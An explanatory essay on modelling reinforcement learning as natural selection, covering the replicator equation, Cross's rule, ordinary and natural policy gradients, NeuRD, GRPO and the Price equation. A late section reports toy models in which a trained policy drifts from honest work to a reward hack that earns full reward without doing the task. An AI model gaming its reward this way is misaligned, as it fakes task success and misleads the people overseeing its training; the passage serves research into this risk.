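# Reinforcement Learning as Evolutionary Selection: Where the Model Holds and Where It Breaks Down

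## What would it mean to model reinforcement learning as natural selection?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a learner tries something, receives a numerical score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. In natural selection, heritable traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common over generations. Both work by trial and error, and neither needs a teacher who knows the right answer, as long as better and worse attempts have different consequences. Psychologists, biologists and computer scientists have compared the two for more than a century. Some of these comparisons are mathematically exact, while others are closer to metaphor. Anyone who models one process as the other has to say what is competing, what counts as a copy, and how closely the mathematics has to match.

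### Reinforcement learning

The learner might be a robot, a program that plays chess or a language model that answers questions. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing actions or outputs. Here the policy is a probability distribution, so in a given situation it might put 70% on one action, 20% on another and 10% on a third. Each action earns a *reward*, which is a number, and the goal of training is a policy with a high expected reward, meaning the average over everything the policy might do. A reward of 5 is good if the policy averages 2 and poor if it averages 9, so many methods use the *advantage*, which is the reward of an action minus the average reward of the current policy.

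The learner sees rewards only for the actions it takes, so it gets no evidence about an action it never tries, however good the result would have been. It therefore needs *exploration*, which means sometimes choosing an action other than its current favourite. A probabilistic policy explores without any added mechanism because it samples its actions, but it explores less as one action becomes much more probable than the others.

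In a neural network the policy depends on the parameters, the adjustable numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that fix what the network computes. The *policy gradient* method changes the parameters in the direction that most increases expected reward, and it estimates that direction from sampled actions and their rewards. The smallest case has one parameter per action, and *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) gives the formulas for it. Action $k$ has a score $\psi_k$, and its probability is $\exp(\psi_k)$ divided by the sum of the same quantity over all actions (the "softmax" formula). Under REINFORCE, one of the oldest policy gradient rules, an action $a$ that earns reward $R$ moves the list of scores in proportion to

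$$(R-\beta)(e_a-\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the list of current probabilities, $e_a$ is a list with a 1 for the chosen action and 0 everywhere else, and $\beta$ is a baseline. Set the baseline to the average reward and $R-\beta$ is the advantage. Suppose an action with probability 0.2 turns out to have an advantage of 1. Its score goes up by 0.8 times the learning rate (the number that sets the size of each step), and the scores of the other actions go down by the same amount between them. If the advantage is −1, all the signs flip.

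Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, estimates a language model's average reward on a prompt from a handful of samples. Suppose the model answers "What is 17 × 24?" four times, with 408, 398, 418 and 428. A checking program gives the correct answer, 408, a reward of 1 and the others 0. The group's mean reward is 0.25 and its standard deviation is about 0.43. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then changes the model's parameters to make every token (a word or piece of a word) in the right answer more likely, including any working before it, and the tokens in the wrong answers less likely. GRPO also limits how far one update can change these probabilities, and it often adds a penalty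 for drifting from a reference model. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update.

### Natural selection

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to what he called its "logical skeleton". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* lists its three parts: individuals vary, the variants differ in fitness, and offspring inherit that fitness. Without variation there is nothing to select among. If all variants are equally fit, only chance changes their numbers. If offspring do not resemble their parents, whatever made the survivors successful is lost when they die.

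Suppose that 10% of the bacteria in a flask carry a mutation and leave 1.2 descendants each per generation, while the rest leave 1. The mean fitness of the population is 1.02, so carriers make up 0.12/1.02, or about 11.8%, of the next generation. Their share grows without any individual bacterium learning or changing.

Fitness in this example is the number of descendants, which describes how fast a variant multiplies. A reward is a score that an update rule converts into a change of probability, and different rules convert it differently. Reward is therefore equivalent to fitness only under some learning rules.

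New variants come from mutation, which is an error in copying, and in sexual species also from recombination, which shuffles the genes of two parents. Neither process is directed toward useful variants. Biologists often picture variants on a *fitness landscape*, where similar variants are close together and height represents fitness. Selection tends to move a population uphill. If the landscape is *rugged*, meaning it has many separate peaks, the population can end up on a low one. Reinforcement learning also has a landscape, in which each point is a setting of the parameters and height represents expected reward.

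### How the comparison arose

In *Animal Intelligence* (1911), the psychologist Edward Thorndike stated the law of effect: of several responses to the same situation, those that satisfy the animal become more firmly connected with the situation and so more likely to recur. He already described this in terms of selection, writing that the response that relieves the animal's difficulty "is selected and connected more firmly" with that difficulty. He also noticed that what satisfies an animal is not always good for it, and gave overeating and alcohol as examples.

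In 1960 another psychologist, Donald Campbell, gave the idea its best-known general form, *blind variation and selective retention*, in which a thinker produces attempts without knowing which will work and keeps those that do. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, recounts that Campbell was careful not to base this on Darwin and did not cite him. One of Campbell's sources, Alexander Bain, had published in 1855, four years before *On the Origin of Species*. "Blind" did not mean random, though Simonton had equated the two in earlier work, which he now considers a mistake. Gary Cziko's *Without Miracles* (1995) quotes Campbell's claim that the process is fundamental to "all genuine increases in knowledge", and Bickhard and Campbell, in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, proposed variation and selection as the best kind of explanation for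 any sort of fit.

In *Selection by consequences*, first published in 1981, B. F. Skinner (1984) described operant conditioning (learning from the consequences of one's own behaviour) as a second kind of selection, alongside natural selection and the evolution of cultures. In *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society*, he credited Thorndike's law of effect with having put the process "fairly explicitly".

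In *Research 1969*, the computer scientist Tom Westerdale (2024) remembers hearing John Holland, the pioneer of genetic algorithms, outline the similarity between learning and evolution in about 1962. But the formulas for the two seemed to differ. In 1986, Westerdale removed the difference for learners that estimate the value of actions in one particular way. He couldn't do the same for another way of estimating value until 2014, when he realised that he had to treat time symmetrically and count the payoffs before an action as well as those after it. He wrote up the proofs in 2024.

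### What are the variants?

In a 2001 account summarised by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Hull, Rodney Langman and Sigrid Glenn define selection as a repeated cycle of replication, variation and interaction with an environment, in which the interaction causes some things to replicate more than others. They meant the definition to apply to immune systems and operant behaviour as well as to organisms. To apply it to reinforcement learning, one has to identify what replicates, and there are four candidates.

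| Competing variants | Copying | Inheritance | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions or outputs within one policy | A rise in probability, so that the same output turns up more often | The updated policy starts from the old probabilities | A fall in probability towards zero |
| Parameter vectors | Duplication of the full list of parameters, usually with small changes | The new vector starts from its parent's numbers | Deletion of the vector |
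| Patterns of computation inside one network | Re-creation of a pattern in another part of the network | The copy keeps the form of the original | Overwriting by a fitter pattern |
| Whole agents in a population | Duplication of an agent, or adoption of its policy by another | The new agent starts with everything its parent had learned | Removal or replacement of the agent |

Actions and outputs fit the algebra of selection best. Their probabilities add up to one, just as the shares of a population do, so one output can gain only at the expense of others. But the population is an imaginary one, made up of all the answers the policy might give, in proportion to their probability. Nothing in it reproduces. Today's "408" does not descend from yesterday's "408", since the network produced both. Variants also never die out completely, because a softmax policy never assigns a probability of exactly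 zero, so a variant that has almost vanished can still turn up and spread again.

Gabora (2013) raised another objection when discussing whether Campbell's scheme explains Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*. Each sketch changes the standard by which the artist judges the next, so successive sketches do not belong to a single generation and cannot compete as if they did. This objection has some force against a learner that updates after every trial, but it weakens as the learning rate falls, because the policy changes less between trials. It is much weaker against GRPO, where the four answers come from the same policy before any update and the same checker grades them all.

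A computer can literally copy a parameter vector by duplicating a file, then change a few of its numbers. Evolutionary algorithms do this with many vectors at once, whereas ordinary policy gradient training changes a single vector in place. Even if we call each update a birth and a death, the new vector has no others to compete with, and the rewards have already shaped it. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) distinguishes selection, in which candidate solutions exist before they meet the problem, from instruction, in which the problem guides their construction. Whether a policy gradient update counts as selection or instruction depends on what one takes the variants to be. Among outputs it looks like selection, because the four sampled answers existed before the checker graded them. Among parameter vectors it is instruction,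 because the new vector did not exist until the rewards had been used to compute it. A good deal of the disagreement over whether reinforcement learning "is" evolution may come from different choices of variant.

The idea of competing patterns inside one network comes from theories of the brain. Hamidi and Deacon trace it to immunology, where the discovery that the body selects among semi-randomly generated antibodies prompted Gerald Edelman to suggest something similar for nerve cells. Later theorists dropped the requirement that cells or connections do the copying. In a 2021 model by Dániel Czégel and colleagues, a population of small networks produces sequences of activity, a fixed code translates each sequence into a candidate solution to a problem, and the sequences spread to neighbouring networks according to how good their solutions are. This is copying in the full sense, though Hamidi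 and Deacon acknowledge that no one knows whether real brains do it. The term "copying" fits less well for an artificial network under policy gradient training, because a stronger connection is not a second copy of a connection. Such training is closer to what Thorndike described in 1911, when he concluded that "the learning of an animal is an instinct of its neurones". In his account, each nerve cell keeps the connections that favour its own life processes and weakens the others, but does not copy any of them.

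Whole agents in a population look most like organisms. *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (2026) derives an equation for how the agents in a population are spread over possible policies. One of its terms multiplies the share of agents with a given policy by that policy's average reward minus the population's average, which is the form selection takes in evolutionary theory. Fitness in this equation follows from how the agents learn and can change as they do, whereas most evolutionary models assume it. A copy of a trained agent also keeps everything the original learned, while biological offspring have to learn much of what their parents knew for themselves.

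The model fits least well in how it relates the thing that selection copies to the thing that interacts with the environment. Richard Dawkins called the first the *replicator* and Hull called the second the *interactor*; they are usually genes and organisms. In reinforcement learning, the output interacts with the environment and earns the reward, while the parameters persist. Each bacterium in the flask carries its own genome, but all of a network's outputs share one set of parameters, so an update that favours one answer also changes the probability of answers that nobody sampled.

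### How strong is the claim?

"Reinforcement learning is natural selection" can mean different things. In the strictest sense, it means that both processes obey the same equation. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) gives an example. For a softmax policy with one score per option, the *natural policy gradient* (a policy gradient that measures step size by the change in probabilities) makes the probabilities follow the replicator equation, the equation of pure selection, exactly. The ordinary policy gradient yields only a "warped" version of it. Both methods end up putting all the probability on the best options. But if two options tie for best, pure selection preserves the ratio between their probabilities, whereas under the ordinary gradient the more probable option gains a larger lead. When the equations match exactly, every theorem about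 the replicator equation also applies to the learning process, but even a small change of method can break the match.

A weaker claim is that the equations agree in a limit. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) presents a theorem that Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin published in 1997 about Cross learning, a simple rule in which each reward raises the probability of the action that earned it. As the step size shrinks towards zero, the path of the probabilities approaches a solution of the replicator equation. A real learner takes steps of finite size on random samples, so three lucky trials in a row can carry it towards a worse action. Very small learning rates average out this luck, as very large populations do in biology. Such a result therefore describes slow learners well over a bounded stretch of time, but it is a poor guide to chance events in a short, fast training run.

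Learning and evolution can also be compared by resemblance alone, with no shared equation. In *Implications From the Analogous Relationship Between Evolutionary and Learning Processes*, Leong, Imaizumi and colleagues (2025) compare a model that has fitted its training data too closely with birds that nest on the ground and lose their broods to rare floods. They also compare the bias a model picks up from its training data with the blind spot in the vertebrate eye, a leftover of evolutionary history. Such parallels can suggest an experiment, but no quantity on one side equals a quantity on the other, so facts about birds establish nothing about models. The parallels also risk being empty. *Without Miracles*, a book in favour of selection theories, concedes that such a theory can be true merely by definition if its advocates word it loosely enough.

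Westerdale's result belongs with the exact ones, and it covers whole sequences of actions. Westerdale (2024), in *Learning Resembles Evolution*, begins from an apparent mismatch. Reinforcement learning adjusts conditional probabilities (what to do, given the present state), whereas evolution changes the overall frequency of a gene or a string of genes. Two actions open to a learner in the same state have the same past, so the learner can ignore the payoffs that came earlier. The overall frequency of an action, however, also depends on how often the learner reaches that state. Westerdale therefore adds the above-average payoff that one can expect before an action to the payoff that one can expect after it, and calls the sum its total value. He proves that for a broad class of update rules the frequency $\varphi$ of any string of moves from state to state changes at the rate

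$$\varphi' = \varphi K \upsilon$$

where $\upsilon$ is the string's total value and $K$ is a constant that sets the speed of learning. Strings of genes follow the same formula, at least roughly, if $\upsilon$ is the average value of the individuals that carry them. He writes "value" on purpose and avoids "fitness", because people use that word sometimes for value and sometimes for reproductive rate.

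Westerdale points out that the proof needs a learner that stores a correct value for every state and a separate probability for every move, and no brain or computer is big enough for that. *Learning Resembles Evolution even when using Temporal Difference* (Westerdale, 2024) works out what happens when the value estimates are biased, as they will be once a learner has to group states together. The equation still holds, but strings of actions spread in proportion to the value they would have if the payoffs were different from the real ones, and the average payoff the learner actually receives can go down.

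## When does a reward-driven update follow the equation of natural selection?

Westerdale's formula covers whole sequences of moves. The mathematics is simpler when a learner faces one situation again and again and picks from a fixed list of actions, and this case is enough to separate the learning rules that match natural selection from those that don't. Let $p_a$ be the probability of action $a$, $r_a$ its average reward, and $J=\sum_b p_b r_b$ the average reward of the whole policy. The replicator equation is

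$$\frac{dp_a}{dt}=p_a(r_a-J)$$

The term in brackets is the action's advantage, which acts as the growth rate of its probability. If the advantage is 0.1, the probability grows at 10% per unit of time, whether it is one half or one in a million. In biology, $p_a$ would be the share of variant $a$ in a population and $r_a$ the rate at which that variant multiplies. A probability of exactly zero stays at zero because the equation has no term for mutation.

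To see how two actions compete, subtract one growth rate from the other. $J$ drops out, leaving

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_a}{p_b}=r_a-r_b$$

The better of any two actions therefore always becomes more likely relative to the worse, however rare it is and whatever other actions are available. A learning rule is not pure selection if the competition between two actions depends on anything except their rewards.

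### Cross's learning rule

The economist John Cross proposed his rule in 1973 as a model of how people learn from payoffs. It needs rewards between 0 and 1. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* states it in full: after playing action $a$ and receiving reward $u$, the learner changes its probabilities to

$$p_a+\alpha u(1-p_a)\quad\text{and}\quad p_b-\alpha u\,p_b\ \text{ for every other action } b$$

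where $\alpha$ is the step size. The chosen action takes a fraction $\alpha u$ of the probability that all the other actions hold.

Nothing in this rule compares a reward with the average. Any reward above zero strengthens the action that earned it, even if every other action would have earned more. The comparison comes from competition, since each action also loses probability whenever the learner plays something else. Adding up the gains and losses, each weighted by how often it happens, gives the expected change in one trial:

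$$p_a\,\alpha r_a(1-p_a)-\sum_{b\neq a}p_b\,\alpha r_b\,p_a=\alpha\,p_a(r_a-J)$$

This is the replicator equation multiplied by the step size. Suppose two actions each have a probability of 50%, their rewards are always 0.9 and 0.6, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. Playing the better action raises its probability to 54.5%, and playing the worse one lowers that probability to 47%. The two outcomes average 50.75%, a rise of 0.75 percentage points, which matches the formula's result of 0.1 × 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.75) = 0.0075.

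The average change matches the selection equation at any step size, but a single learner's path matches it only in the limit of very small steps. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, derived this limit from a version of the stochastic learning theory that Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller developed in the 1950s. They described the result as a "non-biological interpretation" of evolutionary game theory, the branch of mathematics that treats strategies as competing variants. Even in the limit, the match holds only if the learning model meets certain conditions, which the working-paper version sets out.

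The theorem also covers learners whose rewards depend on one another. In the two-player version, stated in *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025), the pair of learners follows the two-population replicator equation of their game as the step size goes to zero. Mathematicians had already worked out where such equations settle, when they cycle and when they become chaotic, so these results carry over to learners of this type with small step sizes.

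With larger steps, luck can determine which action the learner settles on. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) notes that a Cross learner choosing between two actions stops changing once a probability reaches 0 or 1, and a run of early choices can bring it close to either value. With the same two actions, rewarded 0.9 and 0.6, but with $\alpha$ set to 0.5, the learner has about a 13% chance of picking the worse action on the first trial and every trial after that, because each time it picks an action, it becomes more likely to pick that action again.

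Several other rules lead to the same equation. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) includes one in which the learner adds each reward to a running score for the action that earned it. If the learner picks actions in proportion to their scores, the probabilities follow the replicator equation at a gradually falling speed, because each new reward is a smaller part of a growing total. Researchers have also extended the connection to Q-learning, in which a learner estimates the value of each action and uses these estimates to choose. According to *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026), most of this work concerns one-shot games, in which an action determines a payoff but doesn't change the situation the players face next.

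### The natural policy gradient

Differentiating the softmax formula shows how a policy's probabilities respond when its scores $\psi_a$ move:

$$\frac{dp_a}{dt}=p_a\left(\frac{d\psi_a}{dt}-\sum_b p_b\frac{d\psi_b}{dt}\right)$$

Each action's probability grows at a relative rate equal to the rate of change of its score minus the probability-weighted average rate for all the scores. If each score changes at a rate equal to its action's advantage, $r_a-J$, that average is zero and the probabilities follow the replicator equation.

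The natural policy gradient moves the scores at exactly this speed. To see why, imagine changing each score by a small amount $v_a$. Expected reward then goes up by

$$\sum_a p_a(r_a-J)\,v_a$$

and the policy itself changes by about

$$\tfrac12\sum_a p_a(v_a-\bar v)^2$$

where $\bar v$ is the average of the $v_a$ under the policy. The second quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The natural policy gradient picks the changes that gain the most reward for a given KL divergence. Both sums weight each action by its probability, so the weights cancel and the best choice is to make $v_a$ proportional to $r_a-J$. A rare action can have a large change in its score, because this barely alters what the policy does.

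The ordinary policy gradient instead limits the sum $\sum_a v_a^2$, which counts a change to a rare action's score as heavily as a change to a common one's. No weights cancel, so the best $v_a$ is proportional to $p_a(r_a-J)$. In this simple setting, the extra factor $p_a$ accounts for all the differences between the ordinary gradient and natural selection.

### Exponential weights, regret and information

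Computers update in steps, and so do organisms with separate generations. If the rewards are fixed, solving the replicator equation over a period $\eta$ gives

$$p_a^{\text{new}}=\frac{p_a\,e^{\eta r_a}}{\sum_b p_b\,e^{\eta r_b}}$$

Computer scientists call this rule exponential weights, or Hedge. If fitness is $e^{\eta r_a}$, the rule is also the ordinary formula for selection between generations, which multiplies each variant's share by its fitness and divides by the mean fitness. Reward therefore corresponds to the logarithm of fitness. If $\eta$ is 1, the bacteria with 1.2 descendants each in the previous section's flask have a reward of about 0.18, and the others have a reward of 0.

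Hedge comes from the study of learners that have to keep making decisions while their surroundings change, perhaps under the control of an opponent. The usual yardstick there is *regret*, which is how much more the learner would have earned by playing one fixed action from the start. For a learner that follows the replicator equation, regret has a simple form. The regret against action $a$ accumulates at the rate $r_a-J$, which is also the growth rate of $p_a$. After a time $T$ it must therefore equal

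$$\ln\frac{p_a(T)}{p_a(0)}$$

No probability can exceed 1, so the regret can never exceed $\ln(1/p_a(0))$. With 100 actions that start equally likely, this limit is about 4.6, however long the learner goes on and however the rewards change. Updating in steps adds some error, but the average regret per round still goes to zero if $\eta$ shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

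Biologists already knew this quantity by another name. In 1961 Motoo Kimura showed that when selection replaces one gene variant with a better one, the information the population gains is proportional to the growth it misses by adapting gradually. If the better variant starts at 1%, the lineage ends up about 100 times smaller than one that carried only that variant from the beginning, because only one founder in a hundred had it. This factor is the same however strong selection is. The population gains about 6.6 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 100), measured by the KL divergence between its first composition and its last. Critics objected that beneficial mutations hardly hold a population back. The geneticist Joseph Felsenstein attributed the lost growth to natural selection being "less efficient than divine intervention", since the comparison is with a lineage that is already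 adapted.

McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*, tested Kimura's relation on populations of *Escherichia coli* and found that it did not fit. They replaced Kimura's measure of loss, which suits a constant environment, with regret. They proved that the information a population gains cannot exceed its regret, even if the environment changes arbitrarily or the fitness of a variant depends on how common it is. Their bounds held in experiments and recover Kimura's insight. In continuous time, the bound holds because the KL divergence from the starting population is the average, over the present population, of $\ln(p_a(T)/p_a(0))$. This is an average of regrets, so it can't exceed the largest of them.

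McGee and colleagues also show that selection is asymptotically optimal for the basic problem an evolving population faces, and that it gains information more efficiently than comparable processes in complex environments. Gradual change has an advantage there because a learner that always switches to the option with the best record so far can be wrong every time if conditions keep alternating, while a population that still contains some of each variant loses less.

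These guarantees only partly apply to reinforcement learning. In each generation, every variant in a population leaves offspring or fails to, so each generation provides evidence about all of them. Hedge likewise requires the reward of every action in every round. A reinforcement learner usually observes only the reward of the action it took. The Cross learner that settles on the worse action loses 0.3 per trial forever, so its regret grows without limit, even though its average update follows the replicator equation exactly.

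### The ordinary policy gradient

REINFORCE and most of its descendants, including GRPO, use the ordinary gradient. For a softmax policy with one score per action, each score moves at the speed $p_a(r_a-J)$, and putting this into the formula for the probabilities gives

$$\frac{dp_a}{dt}=p_a\left[p_a(r_a-J)-\sum_b p_b^2(r_b-J)\right]$$

An action's probability now enters the update twice, once because the learner must sample the action before its reward can have much effect, and again because a given rise in score adds less probability to a rare action than to a fairly common one.

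Under Cross's rule, too, the learner must sample an action before its success can be reinforced, but each success then has a much greater effect. Suppose an action with a probability of 1% and a reward of 1 competes with a single alternative that earns 0, and both rules use a step size of 0.1. One success raises the action's probability to 10.9% under Cross's rule, compared with 1.2% under REINFORCE with the average reward as the baseline.

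With rewards of 1 and 0 both equations have exact solutions. Under the replicator equation the better action grows at the rate $p(1-p)$ and takes $\ln 99$, or about 4.6, units of time to go from 1% to 50%. Under the policy gradient it grows at $2p^2(1-p)^2$ and takes about 54. The gap widens quickly for rarer actions:

| Starting probability of the better action | Time to reach 50%, replicator equation | Time to reach 50%, policy gradient |
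|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 54 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 506 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | about 500,000 |

A higher learning rate would shorten every time in the last column by the same factor, so it cannot remove the difference. Making the action ten times rarer adds about 2.3 units of time under the replicator equation but multiplies the time by roughly ten under the policy gradient. The policy gradient is just as slow once the action is common, taking another 54 units to go from 50% to 99%.

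GRPO recovers some of the lost speed by dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. When successes are rare, the standard deviation is small, so the division enlarges the update. In this two-action example, with groups large enough to estimate the mean and standard deviation accurately, the 54 units fall to about 10. GRPO recovers less speed with small groups, because many of them contain no correct answer.

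A slow start would matter less if the best action at least kept gaining on its rivals, but the ordinary gradient does not guarantee even that. Consider three actions:

| | Best action | Second action | Worst action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Starting probability | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Advantage | 0.549 | 0.449 | −0.451 |
| Speed of its score, replicator equation | 0.549 | 0.449 | −0.451 |
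| Speed of its score, policy gradient | 0.005 | 0.220 | −0.226 |

Under the replicator equation, the best action gains on the second at a steady rate of 0.1, the difference between their rewards, and overtakes it after about 39 units of time. Under the policy gradient, the best action falls further behind. Both actions are better than average, so both scores rise, but the second action's score rises about 40 times as fast because the learner samples it 49 times as often.

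The best action does eventually dominate. As the worst action disappears, the average reward climbs to about 0.9, the second action's advantage falls to nothing, and only the best action remains above average. By then its probability has fallen to roughly 0.03%, and it needs more than 30,000 units of time to overtake the second action. Average reward would look flat on a graph for nearly all of that period, and an engineer might reasonably conclude that training had finished. The policy could still raise its reward throughout by making the best action more likely, so it isn't stuck at a local peak. GRPO's division doesn't help the best action catch up in relative terms, because it multiplies all three speeds by the same number.

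### How fast the average reward rises

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which links the speed of adaptation to the variation in a population. For the replicator equation with fixed rewards, it takes one line to derive:

$$\frac{dJ}{dt}=\sum_a r_a\,p_a(r_a-J)=\sum_a p_a(r_a-J)^2$$

The right-hand side is the variance of reward under the current policy, which is never negative, so average reward never falls. It stops rising only when every action that still has some probability has the same reward. Fisher's theorem concerned only the part of the variance in fitness that offspring reliably inherit. Here the whole variance counts, because an action's probability carries over from one update to the next without any reshuffling of genes. The result is also a special case of the Price equation, which applies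 to any trait, not only reward.

The ordinary policy gradient has its own version:

$$\frac{dJ}{dt}=\sum_a p_a^2(r_a-J)^2$$

This is never negative either, but squaring the probabilities almost removes the contribution of rare actions. When an action that earns 1 has a probability of 1% and its only rival earns 0, the average reward rises under the replicator equation at a rate equal to the variance, 0.0099. Under the policy gradient the rate is about 0.0002, which is 50 times slower. In the example with three actions, the initial rates are 0.20 under the replicator equation and 0.10 under the policy gradient, yet under the policy gradient the best action is falling behind. A rising average reward is therefore poor evidence that the best available behaviour is spreading.

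Both formulas assume that the rewards don't change. If a reward depends on what other learners do, the average reward can fall even under pure selection. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, defectors always do better than cooperators in the same population, so they spread, and everyone's payoff declines.

### Removing the extra factor

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Omidshafiei, Hennes and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to make policy gradient methods adapt as fast as the replicator equation. It dealt with games in which several learners adapt at once, where an action that is useless now may become valuable when the opponents change. A learner that has nearly abandoned such an action will be slow to pick it up again if its update contains the factor $p_a$.

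The ordinary gradient changes a network's parameters in the direction

$$\sum_a p_a(r_a-J)\,\nabla\psi_a$$

where $\nabla\psi_a$ is the change to the parameters that most increases the score of action $a$. Neural Replicator Dynamics (NeuRD) leaves out the $p_a$. If the learner sees only the action it sampled, it divides the update by that action's probability, plus a small constant so that very rare actions don't cause enormous steps. The method also stops widening the gaps between scores once they pass a threshold. Changing an existing policy gradient program to work this way takes a few lines of code.

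Omidshafiei and colleagues prove that NeuRD is identical to Hedge when there is a single situation, each action has its own score, and the learner sees every reward. They also prove that a learner follows the ordinary policy gradient if it uses a step of the replicator equation to set target probabilities, then takes one gradient step in its parameters to reduce the KL divergence from that target. But a single gradient step doesn't move the probabilities of rare actions far enough towards the target.

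The first tests used rock-paper-scissors with payoffs that favoured certain moves. The measure of success was how much players could still gain by switching to their best replies while their opponents' strategies stayed fixed. At a Nash equilibrium, this gain is zero. NeuRD approached the equilibrium faster than the ordinary gradient, which levelled off short of it. When the payoffs changed twice during training, NeuRD improved in all three phases, while the ordinary gradient again levelled off. NeuRD also came closer to equilibrium in Leduc poker, a small poker game used for testing.

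Omidshafiei and colleagues also trained two-layer neural networks to play Leduc poker, the even smaller Kuhn poker, and Goofspiel, a bidding card game. To make adaptation harder, they reversed the sign of all the rewards at the start of each phase, so that good play became bad play. NeuRD converged faster than the ordinary gradient in all three games. Both methods included a term that rewards randomness, and the experimenters varied its strength. In the second phase of Leduc poker, the ordinary gradient did not match NeuRD at any setting.

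For a single learner with stable rewards, the results were less clear. The DeepMind team put the NeuRD update into IMPALA, a strong policy gradient system of the time, and compared it with IMPALA's published scores on 16 tasks in 3D game worlds. They concluded that NeuRD matched the original, and on most tasks the scores were close. On one task, in which the learner has to pick whichever object it did not see in the previous room, NeuRD scored 48.9 and IMPALA 7.3. But NeuRD scored 0 against IMPALA's 19.1 on a laser-tag task with three opponents, and 22.5 against 34.7 on a task set in a fixed natural landscape. The NeuRD figures are also averages over the best three of 20 runs. The evidence for removing $p_a$ is strong when rewards keep changing, but these scores add little support for removing it when rewards are stable.

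NeuRD doesn't make a large network follow the replicator equation either. The exact result requires a separate score for each action, which the learner can change without affecting the others. In a network, the same parameters produce all the scores, so raising one score also changes the rest. The full natural policy gradient corrects for this overlap as far as the network's flexibility allows, but it requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. NeuRD avoids this computation by correcting only at the final softmax step.

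### Rich-get-richer dynamics

The factor $p_a$ also makes the ordinary gradient, unlike pure selection, widen the lead of the more common of two equally good actions. Suppose a policy fails 90% of the time, succeeds by one method 6% of the time and by another 4% of the time, and both methods earn the same reward. Under the replicator equation, the two methods keep their ratio of 60 to 40 as the failures disappear. Under the policy gradient, the first method has a probability of about 91% and the second about 8% by the time failures are down to 1%.

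In 2026 the research group Geodesic used toy models of this kind to study how a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning affects the outcome. The simplest has three actions, two of which tie for the highest reward. Geodesic proved that the more probable of these two pulls further ahead. Both have the same advantage, so the more probable one's score rises faster. As its lead grows, so does the difference in speed. The process slows towards the end because their shared advantage shrinks as the third action becomes rare.

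The effect matters most when both actions earn the same reward. Geodesic's example is an AI that earns the same reward for completing a coding task whether it is happy or distressed. Whichever state is more common at the start will tend to take over, although nobody chose to favour it. The same mathematics applies to internal patterns of reasoning if each pattern gets the average reward of the behaviour it produces.

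Chance can create the initial lead. Geodesic also simulated training from samples, using a close relative of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. The two best actions began with equal probabilities. With large batches and a low learning rate, the runs stayed fairly close together. With small batches and a high learning rate, they spread out, and many came to strongly favour one of the two actions. Equally fit variants in a small population would also drift apart by chance, but an early lead would not make later gains more likely on average under pure selection, as it does under the policy gradient.

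A third version gives the two successful actions different rewards. One is an honest attempt at a task, which earns 0.8 on average because the model can solve only 80% of the problems. The other is a hack that always earns full reward without doing the work. If the two start out equally likely, the policy learns to hack. If the hack starts out rare enough, the policy learns honest work first, as in the example where the second-best action pulled ahead. With enough further training it still moves to the hack, since the continuous version of this model always ends at the highest reward. In the sampled version, even if the hack starts out rare, the model may happen to try it early and build on it.

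The length of the honest phase depends heavily on the learning rule. Once failures have disappeared, a hack with a probability of 1% and a reward advantage of 0.2 over honest work takes about 23 units of time to reach 50% under the replicator equation and about 270 under the policy gradient. The factor that slows the discovery of good but rare behaviour also slows the spread of rare hacks, so a correction like NeuRD's would remove some of this protection.

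Geodesic warns that its toy models "definitely aren't proof" that large language models behave in the same way. The toy models have three actions, a single task and one score per action, and the group lists more actions, several tasks and other kinds of policy as open questions. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* provides the closest evidence from trained networks, having found similar learning in language models. The researchers had built those models as mixtures of different behaviours, so the competing variants were there from the start in known proportions.

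## Do traits spread in a trained model as they do in a breeding population?

The replicator equation tracks each action separately. A language model has too many possible answers for that, and the people who train one often care more about properties that many answers share, such as flattery, length or the use of headings. Similarly, breeders choose parents for one trait and watch how average traits change across the whole stock, including traits they didn't select for. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears, curled tails and shorter, wider snouts.

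Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, argue that reinforcement learning can do the same to a language model. They use the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. The equation applies to a training step almost unchanged.

### The Price equation for one training step

Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the model produces output $y$ before an update, and $p^{\text{new}}(y)$ the probability afterwards. Their ratio is

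$$\omega(y)=\frac{p^{\text{new}}(y)}{p(y)}$$

An output with $\omega=1.1$ has become 10% more likely. The ratio takes the place of relative fitness, which in biology is a variant's growth compared with the population average. The average of $\omega$ over the old policy is exactly 1, because the new probabilities must add up to one.

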